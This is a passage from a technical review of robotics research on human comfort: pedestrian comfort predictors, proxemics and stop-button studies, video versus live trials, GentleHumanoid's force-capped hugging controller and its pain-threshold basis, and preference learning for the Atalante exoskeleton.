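In an invented example of how the composite works, a robot drives at 1.4 meters per second (2 points) and swerves with a curvature of 1 per meter, or a turning radius of 1 meter (2 points). It passes 0.9 meters to the side of a pedestrian (2 points). The robot and pedestrian are 1.2 meters apart when the projected time to collision reaches its minimum of 0.6 seconds, and that distance adds 2 points. The total is already 8, so the composite predicts comfort whatever the remaining two variables add. But the distance and time predictors both indicate discomfort, because the robot comes within a meter and the time to collision falls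 below 0.7 seconds.

At 2.8 meters per second, the robot would lose its 2 points for speed, but its swerve and sideways distance would together still earn 4 points, enough to predict comfort. Those are the two variables with no statistically significant relationship to comfort. Jafari and colleagues suggest using the composite as a reward for path planners but have not yet done so. A planner trained on it could learn to pass at full speed with a well-shaped swerve, which would be the kind of over-optimization seen in motion generators.

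### What the movement data leave out

None of the six variables measures when the robot begins to move aside. *Look Further* (2026) tested this in a pilot study for a delivery robot in a residential building. Participants preferred a robot that started in the middle of the corridor and moved to the side. They found it uncomfortably close when it reacted at 6 meters, and some found it confusing when it reacted at 10 meters, so the developers chose 8. Moving aside early can also make the robot's path more legible.

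The person's role matters too. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, add a personal parameter, $\rho$, to a safety index based on distance and speed:

$$\mathrm{GSI}=\left[\frac{d-\left(s\,\frac{v^2}{2A}+D_{\min}\right)}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho}.$$

The program limits the result to between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). Here $d$ is the distance between person and robot, $v$ is the speed at which that distance changes, and $A$ is the robot's maximum deceleration, so $v^2/2A$ is the robot's stopping distance. The sign $s$ depends on whether the two are approaching or separating. $D_{\min}$ is 0.46 meters and $D_{\max}$ is 3.7 meters, both from Hall's zones. A lower $\rho$ means a person feels safer at the same distance.

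They fitted $\rho$ to questionnaire answers from 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation. A wheeled robot carried 31 of them, the "casualties", while the other 30 stood by. The average $\rho$ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, so a stationary robot 2 meters away would score 0.81 for a typical casualty and 0.49 for a typical bystander. Casualties may tolerate a close robot because it has come to fetch them, but that doesn't mean they feel safer. They gave lower safety ratings than bystanders, 3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.29.

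The fitted index can also mislead. Between the first and second trials, the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11, but the index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues conclude from the index that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. If the index is supposed to represent how safe people feel, the casualties' ratings are better evidence.

Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, studied social impressions of a robot arm in a manufacturing task. The arm either sped up or slowed down to avoid the person, at a short or a long distance, and each of 111 participants experienced all four combinations. Participants found the arm more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough when it slowed down than when it sped up. Distance had no significant effect on these impressions, and neither factor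 changed how demanding the task felt. People preferred the slower robot in the hallway study, but both results may hold, because a robot that seems confident is not necessarily comfortable to stand beside. Lopez and colleagues did not measure perceived safety but plan to study it next.

These experiments leave the effect of culture largely untested. Jafari and colleagues' volunteers were similar in age, mostly familiar with mobile robots and more trusting of them than average, so a broader group might rate the same encounters lower.

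### Stop buttons and pupils

The hallway robot kept the same shape, but a humanoid can change how much space it takes up without moving its feet. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a Booster T1, a humanoid 1.18 meters tall, walk at 0.4 meters per second toward each of 41 seated people, who pressed a mouse button to stop it when it came as close as they found comfortable. The team tested four arm positions in a narrow room and a wide one. The distances below run from the center of the robot to the center of the chair.

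| Forward reach of the arms | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance within which 80% of stops fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Fully extended arms added 31 to 36 centimeters to the average stopping distance, less than the arms' 45-centimeter reach, so on average people let the robot's hands come closer than they had let its chest come when its arms were down. More cautious people reacted more strongly, and the 80% distance grew by 59 centimeters. A single average would hide this difference, and a planner that tracked only the robot's base would miss the effect of the arms.

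Gao and colleagues calculate that a robot with its arms out could walk to within 1.47 meters of a person, then lower its arms and continue to 1.10 meters, while keeping the predicted chance that the person would stop it at or below 20%. They have not tested how people react when a robot lowers its arms in front of them.

A stop button measures an absolute limit more directly than ratings or comparisons do. Ratings are hard to compare between people because one person's 4 may be another's 3. Comparisons avoid that problem, but they show only which encounter was better, and the pedestrian has to remember the first while judging the second. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that perceived safety is closely related to a sense of control, so people holding a stop button may let a robot come closer than they would in a real corridor. The recorded distance also depends on the person's reaction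 time and the robot's braking. *Robot to human approaches* describes an older method that used a handheld "Comfort Level Device" to collect people's reactions during the approach, which researchers then matched with distances.

Physiological measures don't require asking people anything, but they are hard to interpret. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the narrow room made people's pupils widen more and lowered comfort ratings slightly, but did not detectably change where they stopped the robot. In the wide room, pupils widened more when the robot's arms were down than when they were fully extended, although people rated the lowered arms as more comfortable. This is possibly because the robot came closer with its arms down before people stopped it. Pupils also respond to attention and mental effort, so a wide pupil does not necessarily indicate fear.

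Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, tried to predict comfort from eye movements and pupil size. Nineteen people made small talk with Ameca, a stationary humanoid 1.87 meters tall with a silicone face, for three minutes at each of four distances. Average comfort fell only from 8.3 out of 10 at 2 meters to 7.6 at half a meter. Everyone started at the farthest distance and moved closer, so boredom could explain some of the drop. The best model classified 67% of the recordings correctly, but the published scores imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 64% of the time.

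### When a video is enough

Live trials are slow and expensive, so many researchers show people videos instead. Woods, Walters and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*. A PeopleBot, a roughly human-sized wheeled robot, brought each seated participant a TV remote from the front, left or right. Participants also watched videos of the same approaches, with an actor in the chair.

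| Judgment | Same answer live and on video |
|---|---|
| Least preferred direction | 85% |
| Speed | 87% |
| Stopping distance | 60% to 80%, depending on direction |
| Most preferred direction | about 58% |

Both methods showed that people disliked a direct approach from the front, which the researchers had expected them to prefer. But video did not predict well which approach each person liked best. Almost everyone preferred the left or the right, and given how many chose each side, random matching would produce about 44% agreement.

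A larger study with 42 people, *Methodological Issues in HRI* (2006), added people who were standing in the open, sitting at a table or standing against a wall. The two methods again largely agreed. Summarizing the results in *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, Walters, Lohse and colleagues report that people disliked a frontal approach most when sitting or standing with their backs to a wall, and found it acceptable when standing in the open. The researchers recommend video for pilot studies and expect it to be less suitable for trials that involve more interaction.

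Virtual reality gives people a better sense of scale, but they can still keep a different distance from a virtual robot than from a real one. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites one experiment in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one, and another in which such differences shrank over time.

Video therefore seems good enough for rejecting an approach that most people dislike, or for choosing a few movements to test live. It is much weaker for setting a distance in centimeters or adapting a robot to one person. Video can also leave out cues that people use. In Gao and colleagues' study, 29 of the 41 participants said the sound of the approaching robot influenced when they stopped it.

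### A humanoid in the street

Pedestrians may also have an opinion about whether a robot should be there at all. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, showed 25 people pairs of AI-generated images of the same street in Seoul and asked which looked safer. The images showed the street with a humanoid, a small delivery robot or no robot, by day and at night.

| Comparison | Chosen by day | Chosen at night |
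|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 51% | 68% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 19% | 37% |

When choosing directly between the two robots, respondents picked the humanoid only 24% of the time. Fifteen of them explained what had mattered most. One man had seen a video of a humanoid thrashing on the ground after a fall, "like a seizure", and worried about being near one. Others feared a malfunction or said they would be scared to meet a humanoid at night. A woman in her thirties felt uneasy because she could not tell what the humanoid was for, although the survey described it to everyone as patrolling the street and helping pedestrians. Some instead found a robot on a dark street reassuring because it seemed to be watching over them.

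The percentages are only indicative because there were so few respondents, none of them in their forties or over 60. The images were also still, so nobody judged how the robots moved. The researchers gave the same task to two AI models told to answer as Korean residents, but the models were a poor substitute for a larger sample. When given personas that matched the respondents by age and gender, the models chose the humanoid over the delivery robot in only 4% and 7% of comparisons.

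The hallway predictor could not measure most of these worries. It scores how a robot passes, so a humanoid that kept its distance and swerved smoothly would score well even if the pedestrian was afraid it would fall on her or would have preferred not to share the street with it.

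## A humanoid that hugs and helps people stand: GentleHumanoid

A robot that hugs people or helps them out of a chair has to press on their bodies, so their comfort depends mostly on how hard it pushes. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a whole-body controller that lets the Unitree G1's arms give way when someone resists. An adjustable cap of 5 to 15 newtons limits how hard each part of the arm should push, and the highest setting is about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. The team chose this range from a safety standard and earlier studies of comfort, without collecting preference judgments.

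### Why exact tracking pushes harder

Suppose a robot copies a hug recorded with a slim partner while hugging someone larger. Its hands stop at the person's back, but their targets lie 16 centimeters farther in. The robot's motors behave like springs, pushing harder the farther a joint is from its commanded angle. A controller rewarded for exact tracking can also learn to command angles beyond the target to close the remaining gap. *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes how a hand presses on a surface when its target lies inside it.

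Adding pushes to training does not make a controller yield if the reward stays the same. In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three controllers on a simulated G1, using steady pulls of 5 and 10 newtons on the torso, wrists and legs. With the ordinary tracking controller, the pulled body part moved 10.0 centimeters on average. With a version that had trained with pulls but kept its tracking reward, it moved only 6.8 centimeters, because that controller had learned to resist. With CompliantBot, which reduces the tracking reward during a pull and rewards a lower force, it moved 18.8 centimeters. Resistance can also endanger the robot. In one simulated dance with a spring attached to the wrist, the ordinary controller resisted until the growing force made the robot fall.

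### A virtual spring with a cap

GentleHumanoid changes the motion that the controller has to imitate. During training, a simple reference model computes how each shoulder, elbow and hand should move when something pushes on it. The model treats each of these six points as a mass $M$ of 0.1 kilograms under two forces:

$$M\ddot{x}=f_{\mathrm{drive}}+f_{\mathrm{interact}},\qquad f_{\mathrm{drive}}=K_p(x_{\mathrm{tar}}-x)+K_d(v_{\mathrm{tar}}-v).$$

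Here $x$ and $v$ are the point's position and velocity, $\ddot{x}$ is its acceleration, and $x_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{tar}}$ come from the target motion. The driving force comes from a virtual spring of stiffness $K_p$, which pulls the point toward its target, and a damper of strength $K_d$, which keeps it from oscillating.

The second force simulates a person with another spring, $f_{\mathrm{interact}}=K_s(x_{\mathrm{anchor}}-x)$, whose anchor depends on the type of contact. In a resistive contact, such as arms closing around a back, the anchor stays where the contact began, so pressing farther meets more resistance. In a guiding contact, such as someone moving the robot's arm aside, the anchor comes from a posture in recorded human movement. Using a complete posture ensures that the forces on the shoulder, elbow and hand are consistent with each other. The program varies $K_s$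 from 5 to 250 newtons per meter and applies forces to one point, one arm or both arms. It leaves the robot undisturbed 40% of the time.

The cap $\tau$ shrinks the driving force whenever it is too large, without changing its direction:

$$f_{\mathrm{limited}}=\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert f_{\mathrm{drive}}\rVert}\right)f_{\mathrm{drive}}.$$

The cap also sets the stiffness, $K_p=\tau/0.05$ with distance in meters, so a motionless point reaches the cap when it is 5 centimeters from its target. With a cap of 10 newtons, the stiffness is 200 newtons per meter.

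In the hug with targets 16 centimeters inside the person's back, a hand that has pressed in 4 centimeters is still 12 centimeters from its target. The spring therefore gives 200 × 0.12 = 24 newtons, which the cap multiplies by 10/24 to get 10 newtons. If the simulated back has a stiffness of 250 newtons per meter, it resists with 250 × 0.04 = 10 newtons, so the hand stays there. Without the cap, the hand would settle 7.1 centimeters in and press with 17.8 newtons. Moving the target another 20 centimeters inward would raise the uncapped force to 40 newtons, but the capped force would stay at 10.

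The controller earns reward when the simulated robot's arms match the positions, velocities and contact forces in this model. Training varies the force cap and gives the controller its current value, so an operator can change the cap later without retraining. A separate penalty for unsafe force doesn't start until the force is 10 newtons above the cap. At the gentlest setting, where the cap is 5 newtons, the penalty starts at 15 newtons.

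The controller that runs on the robot has to infer contact from recent joint positions and its own recent commands, because it receives no force measurement. Other designs obtain the force more directly. The controller in *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* uses measured force to correct its hand targets, and *Minimalist Compliance Control* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates contact force from motor current or voltage.

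### Does 15 newtons hurt?

Lu and colleagues justify the cap by converting it to pressure. In their extreme case, 15 newtons act on 0.25 square centimeters, which gives 60 newtons per square centimeter. They compare this with limits of 120 for the chest and 160 for the back and shoulder from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. For a more realistic hug, they assume a contact area of 16 square centimeters, so forces of 5 to 15 newtons give 3.1 to 9.4 kilopascals, which they round to 3 to 9. The arithmetic is right, but both cases are weaker support for the cap than they seem.

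The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study for the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the subjects were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metal workers. A machine pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force, and DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that subjects pressed a button when they reached their pain threshold. The limits therefore mark where pain begins for healthy adults who could stop the test. DGUV warns that the results do not readily apply to sick people, and many people who need help standing up are ill or frail. The study also included no children. The limits remain in use, and Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the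 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a standard for industrial robots, adopted the specification's contact methods unchanged.

Pain thresholds varied widely. At the jaw muscle, the median was 15 newtons and the 10th percentile was 9. Applied through the same plunger, GentleHumanoid's highest setting would therefore have hurt about half of these adults at the jaw. Lu and colleagues compare the cap only with limits for the torso and arms, but a robot's hand could land on the face of someone who is short, seated or badly aligned. The neck needs even more care. Behrens and Pliske (2019) report in *Human-Robot Collaboration* that they excluded the neck muscle from later pain tests for the same insurer because physicians considered the risk of injury unacceptable.

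The 0.25-square-centimeter comparison also mixes two kinds of pressure. Its 60 newtons per square centimeter is an average over the patch, whereas the Mainz study measured peaks. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the study's plunger had a face of 1.96 square centimeters. A force of 15 newtons on that face gives an average of 7.7 newtons per square centimeter, but the median peak at the jaw was 66, more than eight times as high. If the peak in Lu and colleagues' example were only three times the average, it would exceed both torso limits. Such a small contact also counts as sharp, and the specification does not allow sharp shapes on collaborative robots.

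With the larger contact area, the comparison is too easy to pass. A limit of 120 newtons per square centimeter would allow 1,920 newtons on 16 square centimeters, nearly the weight of 200 kilograms. Behrens and Pliske explain that pressure limits apply to small, fairly hard edges, and separate force limits apply to blunt surfaces. The permitted force rises with the contact area until it reaches the force limit, then stays the same. A hug is mostly blunt contact, so the force limits are relevant, but Lu and colleagues do not compare their cap with them. Fifteen newtons spread over a healthy adult's back is still unlikely to hurt.

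A hug could meet the limits in ISO/TS 15066 and still be uncomfortable, because the standard treats unintended contact as a hazard and uses pain as the limit. Lu and colleagues also cite a study of children's hugs and another on the parts that fasten a person to a standing rehabilitation robot. The table converts all these figures to the same contact area.

| Setting or benchmark | Pressure | Force on 16 cm² |
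|---|---|---|
| Lowest cap | 3.1 kPa | 5 N |
| Middle cap | 6.3 kPa | 10 N |
| Children's soft hugs | below 7 kPa | below 11 N |
| Highest cap | 9.4 kPa | 15 N |
| Comfort recommendation for the rehabilitation robot | below 13 kPa | below 21 N |
| Children's strong hugs | about 18 kPa | about 29 N |
| ISO/TS 15066 pressure limit for the chest | 1,200 kPa | 1,920 N |

These comparisons make the range plausible for a well-placed hug. But adults may want a robot to hug them more or less firmly than children hug, and people may accept pressure from a medical device that they would dislike in an embrace. The pressure also depends on the contact area. If the edge of a forearm pressed with 10 newtons on 4 square centimeters, the pressure would be 25 kilopascals, higher than both comfort benchmarks and the children's strong hugs.

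### Hugs with and without alignment

Lu and colleagues compared GentleHumanoid with two tracking controllers, one trained without pushes and the other with pushes of up to 30 newtons on its hands. In simulation, they pulled on the robot's arms as a person might when trying to leave a hug. On the real G1, they pulled the wrist with a force gauge, with GentleHumanoid's force cap at 10 newtons.

| Force | GentleHumanoid | Trained without pushes | Trained with pushes |
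|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, simulated hug | about 10 N | above 20 N | above 13 N |
| Elbow and shoulder, simulated hug | 7–10 N | 15–20 N | 15–20 N |
| Wrist, real robot | about 10 N | 24.6 N | 51.1 N |

Training with pushes made the hand yield more in the simulated hug, but on the real robot, the arm trained with pushes was twice as hard to move as the one trained without them. The two tests used different postures and pulls, so the hardware may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, the result shows why low force in simulation is not enough evidence for a robot that touches people.

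The team then had the G1 hug a mannequin with pressure sensors around its waist, again with a cap of 10 newtons. When the mannequin stood in the right place, GentleHumanoid spread moderate pressure over the contact area, while the other controllers produced concentrated peaks, which were most severe with the controller trained without pushes. When the researchers deliberately misaligned the mannequin, GentleHumanoid's force stayed bounded, but the other controllers pressed harder, became unstable or failed to keep up the hug. The paper presents these results as pressure maps and force curves, without averages from repeated hugs. The test also didn't include the movements a person might make during a hug, such as breathing, leaning in or trying to leave.

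To avoid misalignment with real people, Lu and colleagues built a system that estimates a person's body shape from a camera image and moves the robot's hands to suit her waist. The system also needs motion-capture markers on a hat to locate her. They report "stable and comfortable hugging motions" with participants of different heights and builds, but give no ratings, questionnaire results or other measure of comfort. The adjustable force limit would make comfort easy to measure. Participants could try hugs at 5, 10 and 15 newtons and choose the one they liked best, or set the limit themselves with a dial.

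The evidence for helping people stand is weaker, because the paper shows the robot supporting someone with its hand, elbow and shoulder but reports no forces. A 60-kilogram person weighs about 590 newtons. If all six points on the robot's arms pushed straight up with 15 newtons each, they would carry 90 newtons, or 15% of the person's weight. That may be enough to steady the person but not to lift them. If they lost their balance and grabbed the robot, an arm designed to yield at 15 newtons could give way.

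### What the cap cannot guarantee

The cap limits a force in the reference model, so the real force on a person's skin depends on how well the learned controller reproduces the model's behavior on a physical robot. Lu and colleagues report that the real force occasionally exceeded the cap by 1 to 3 newtons, and they don't prove a maximum. They suggest adding touch sensors for more precise control. Even a controller that enforces a force limit directly would need assumptions about the person, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold only if the models of contact and injury are right. The cap also applies to each point separately, so two hands and two elbows at 10 newtons each could press with a total of 40 newtons.

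Li and colleagues tested the released GentleHumanoid controller in the simulated pulls described earlier. It let the pulled part move 13.4 centimeters, compared with 10.0 for the ordinary controller. But when a soft spring did the pulling, the average force was 6.89 newtons, only slightly below the ordinary controller's 7.04, and CompliantBot's was somewhat lower at 6.56. The test was not ideal for GentleHumanoid, because many of the pulls were on the torso and legs and it had learned compliance only in its arms. The spring force was also capped at 5 or 10 newtons, which limited how much the controllers' results could differ. GentleHumanoid failed to complete about 5% of these trials, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary controller.

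Impacts need a separate limit, because the arm cannot yield to someone it has not yet touched. Zanella and colleagues model body tissue as a spring. If the body part cannot move away, all the robot's kinetic energy goes into compressing the tissue, and the peak force follows from

$$\frac{1}{2}mv^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad F=v\sqrt{km}.$$

Here $m$ is the effective mass of the moving part of the robot, $v$ its speed and $k$ the stiffness of the tissue. If a 2-kilogram part moving at half a meter per second hits tissue with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter, the peak force is 112 newtons. The formula does not include the 15-newton cap. ISO/TS 15066 does allow at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second as in longer ones, because people tolerate brief loads better.

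Limiting the energy of an impact does not limit the pressing that follows. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a robot arm, an energy limit lowered the estimated peak force from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but the arm then kept pressing with about 9 newtons, just as it had without the limit. A hugging robot therefore needs a cap on pressing force as well as a limit on impact energy. It also needs protection against falls, which the cap does not cover. A 35-kilogram G1 weighs 343 newtons, and if it toppled onto the person it was hugging, limiting the force of its hands would not help much. Standards for whole robots have to address that risk.

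The later paper *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) trains a G1 with a simulated partner whose body can collide with it. Training rewards contact forces within a "comfortable band" and penalizes contact by the wrong body parts. This models contact between two bodies more directly than GentleHumanoid's virtual springs do, but as in DIGHT's training, no person rates the force.

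### Preference as a number

In GentleHumanoid, an operator expresses a preference by setting the cap. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, use a similar control for walking. Their humanoid, a Booster T1, has to follow velocity commands but also let people guide it by pushing or pulling. To compare the two goals, they treat a steady force $F$ as a request to walk at velocity $kF$, where $k$ is a fixed conversion factor. The robot earns

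$$w_c\,e^{-\lVert v-v_c\rVert^2/\sigma}+w_f\,e^{-\lVert v-kF\rVert^2/\sigma},\qquad w_c+w_f=2,$$

plus rewards for stable and efficient movement. $v$ is its actual velocity, $v_c$ the commanded one, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Suppose the command is 1 meter per second forward, someone pulls backward with 20 newtons, and $k$ is 0.02. The pull then counts as a request to walk backward at 0.4 meters per second. With all the weight on $w_c$ the robot should keep going, and with all the weight on $w_f$ it should back up. Training covers the whole range of weights, so one controller can switch between these behaviors while walking.

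With all the weight on yielding, a pull of about 10 newtons moved the real robot. With a conventional controller, moving it took more than 25 newtons and often exceeded the gauge's 30-newton limit. The yielding setting was also the most stable in simulation, where the researchers pushed each version with 40 newtons for one second in 20 trials. It never fell, while the setting that favored commands stayed up in 90% of trials and the conventional controller in 45%. At 50 newtons, the three stayed up in 50%, 35% and 0% of trials, respectively.

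These weights are preferences only in the sense that someone enters them. The researchers did not ask people how easily they wanted to move the robot, and they used no preference pairs. Other humanoid systems surveyed in *KPI* (2026) leave the choice to an operator, fix it in the training data or let a language model set the stiffness. None of these arrangements ensures that the person in contact with the robot chooses the setting.

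Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, discuss both GentleHumanoid and Leng and colleagues' controller. They see an advantage in keeping preferences as adjustable inputs, because people can inspect and reverse them without retraining the robot. But they warn that an incorrect preference about force can be a safety issue as well as a quality issue. The robot may hurt someone in a hug if the force cap is too high, or let them fall as they stand up if it is too low.

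GentleHumanoid makes this harder to manage because the same number sets both the robot's gentleness and its safety limit. An operator who raises the cap for a firmer hug also raises the force at which the robot should stop pushing. A safer design would fix a maximum for each body part and let the person choose only below it. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) points to a related idea in the PrioriTouch system, conservatively scaling pain-based limits to reflect people's contact preferences. Each maximum would still need evidence from the people the robot is meant to help, including those the Mainz study left out.

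## A walking exoskeleton tuned by its wearer: Atalante

Another way to keep a person's preferences within safe limits is to compute a set of acceptable movements first and let the person choose only among those. Researchers, mostly at Caltech, did this with Atalante, an exoskeleton that Wandercraft designed for people who cannot move their legs. Its 12 motorized joints move the wearer's legs, allowing them to walk without crutches. The wearer tries a series of precomputed gaits and reports whether each felt better or worse than the last.

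### Why the wearer has to judge

Many exoskeletons only add force to steps that the wearer takes herself. Designers often tune these by measuring the wearer's energy use, assuming that a good setting makes walking easier. Atalante's motors move the wearer's legs instead. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured their volunteers' energy use and found that it gave no information about which gaits they preferred.

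The program that computes the gaits usually minimizes the mechanical energy needed to cover a given distance, but nobody has established how that energy relates to comfort. A simulator could confirm that the machine stays upright, but every gait in the set should already do that. The wearer therefore has to judge the gaits from her own experience, and because walking inside a machine is unfamiliar, she can compare two gaits more reliably than she can score one.

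### CoSpar: learning from twenty walks

The 2019 paper introduced CoSpar, an algorithm that assumes each gait $x$ has a hidden utility $f(x)$ for the wearer. It represents its knowledge of $f$ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which similar gaits tend to have similar utilities. The covariance between two gaits is

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

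where $s^2$ sets how much utilities vary and $\ell$ sets how far one answer's influence reaches. For step length, the team used an $\ell$ of 3 centimeters. The utilities of two gaits then have a correlation of 0.95 if their steps differ by 1 centimeter, 0.61 if they differ by 3, and almost zero if they differ by 10. An answer about one gait therefore also counts as evidence about its neighbors.

CoSpar also allows for mistakes. It sets the probability that the wearer prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ at

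$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{f(x_1)-f(x_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise in her judgment. If the two utilities differ by exactly $\sigma$, she picks the better gait 76% of the time.

After each answer, CoSpar updates its utility estimate for every gait and chooses the next gait by Thompson sampling. It draws one utility function at random from the updated distribution, and the exoskeleton walks with the gait that this function rates highest. Suppose gait A has an estimated utility of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gait B has an estimated utility of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two estimates are independent, B is rated higher than A in 26% of draws, so CoSpar still sometimes tries it. If further answers reduce B's standard deviation to 0.1 but leave its estimated utility at 0.3, that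 share falls to 8%.

The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. CoSpar records this as a comparison in which she preferred the suggested gait, although she has not tried it. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software toolbox combining CoSpar with its two successors, recommends treating suggestions as less reliable than comparisons, because someone may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable.

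Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar on 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimeters. Each took 20 walks and compared each walk only with the previous one, since people had trouble remembering more than two walks. They then tried gaits with high, average and low estimated utility in random order and ranked them blind. All three people's rankings matched the estimates, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening by guessing. But these gaits were far apart in estimated utility, so the test does not show whether CoSpar found the best gait or only a good one.

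### LineCoSpar: one line at a time

CoSpar has to update its estimate for every available gait. That is manageable for one or two parameters, but if six parameters can each take ten values, there are a million combinations. Their covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, or about 8 terabytes at standard precision, and the program would have to recompute it while the wearer waited.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoid this with LineCoSpar. On each trial, the program takes the gait it currently rates highest and draws a line through it in a random direction across the six-dimensional space. It places $m$ evenly spaced gaits on the line, adds every gait that has already received feedback, and applies Thompson sampling to this short list. Each earlier trial contributes at most two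 gaits, the one the wearer tried and the one she suggested, so on trial $t$ the list has at most

$$m+2(t-1)$$

entries. With $m=10$, the maximum on trial 20 is 10 + 38 = 48, and the matrix has 2,304 entries instead of a trillion. The list grows with the number of trials but not with the number of parameters.

LineCoSpar also replaces $\Phi$ with the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model, whose heavier tails reduce the effect of a surprising answer. The line method works especially well when preferences for different parameters are correlated, as when someone who likes short steps also likes quick ones. It saves only computation. A wearer who takes 30 walks still tries at most 30 of the million gaits, and the algorithm infers the wearer's preferences for the rest by assuming that similar gaits feel similar.

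### Six wearers

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton tested LineCoSpar. The program varied the length, duration, width and height of their steps and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched. The volunteers started and stopped each walk themselves and could repeat a gait before giving feedback. After 30 trials, they entered a validation round without being told. In four comparisons, each person judged the gait with the highest estimated utility against a randomly chosen one.

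The last three columns of the table show how often three formulas for balance predicted each person's choices.

| Wearer | Height | Preferred step length | Validation comparisons won | Dynamic formula | Static formula | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 cm | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 167 cm | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 164 cm | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
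| 4 | 180 cm | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 163 cm | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 166 cm | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 87.5% |

The learned gaits won 20 of the 24 comparisons, so the algorithm clearly learned something about the wearers' preferences. But comparison with a random gait is a weak test, because a gait better than only 80% of the alternatives would still win all four of a wearer's comparisons 41% of the time. The method seems to have failed for wearer 4. The data don't show whether this wearer answered inconsistently, changed preferences during the session, or had a utility function that the algorithm did not find in 30 trials.

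The preferred gaits also differed in ways that body size does not explain. The tallest person chose the shortest steps. Dividing step length by step duration gives speeds from about 9 to 16 centimeters per second, around a tenth of normal walking pace.

To explain the differences, Tucker and colleagues modeled the wearer and exoskeleton as a single mass balancing at a constant height $z_0$:

$$\ddot{x}_{\mathrm{CoM}}=\frac{g}{z_0}\left(x_{\mathrm{CoM}}-x_{\mathrm{CoP}}\right).$$

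Here $x_{\mathrm{CoM}}$ is the position of the center of mass, $x_{\mathrm{CoP}}$ is the point under the feet where the ground's push is centered, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. If the center of mass is 90 centimeters above the ground and 5 centimeters ahead of $x_{\mathrm{CoP}}$, the body accelerates forward at 0.55 meters per second squared. In statically stable walking, the center of mass stays above the supporting foot or feet. Dynamically stable walking lets the body tip toward the next step, as in ordinary human walking.

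The static formula favors gaits that keep the center of mass close to the point of pressure. The dynamic formula favors a small distance between the swinging foot and its next foothold. The combined formula weights several such terms, and the researchers fitted the weights for each wearer to the other five wearers' choices. They conclude that the dynamic and combined formulas capture the preferences of five wearers, while wearer 5 preferred gaits closer to static stability. The combined formula predicted more than half of the choices of everyone except wearer 5, which supports this conclusion. But the dynamic formula alone doesn't support it, because it did no better than chance for wearer 3 and worse than the static formula for wearer 6. Each percentage also comes from only a handful of comparisons.

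Skipping individual tuning may work poorly for some wearers. A formula fitted to the other five people predicted wearer 5's choices incorrectly 87.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

### ROIAL: mapping preferences instead of finding a favorite

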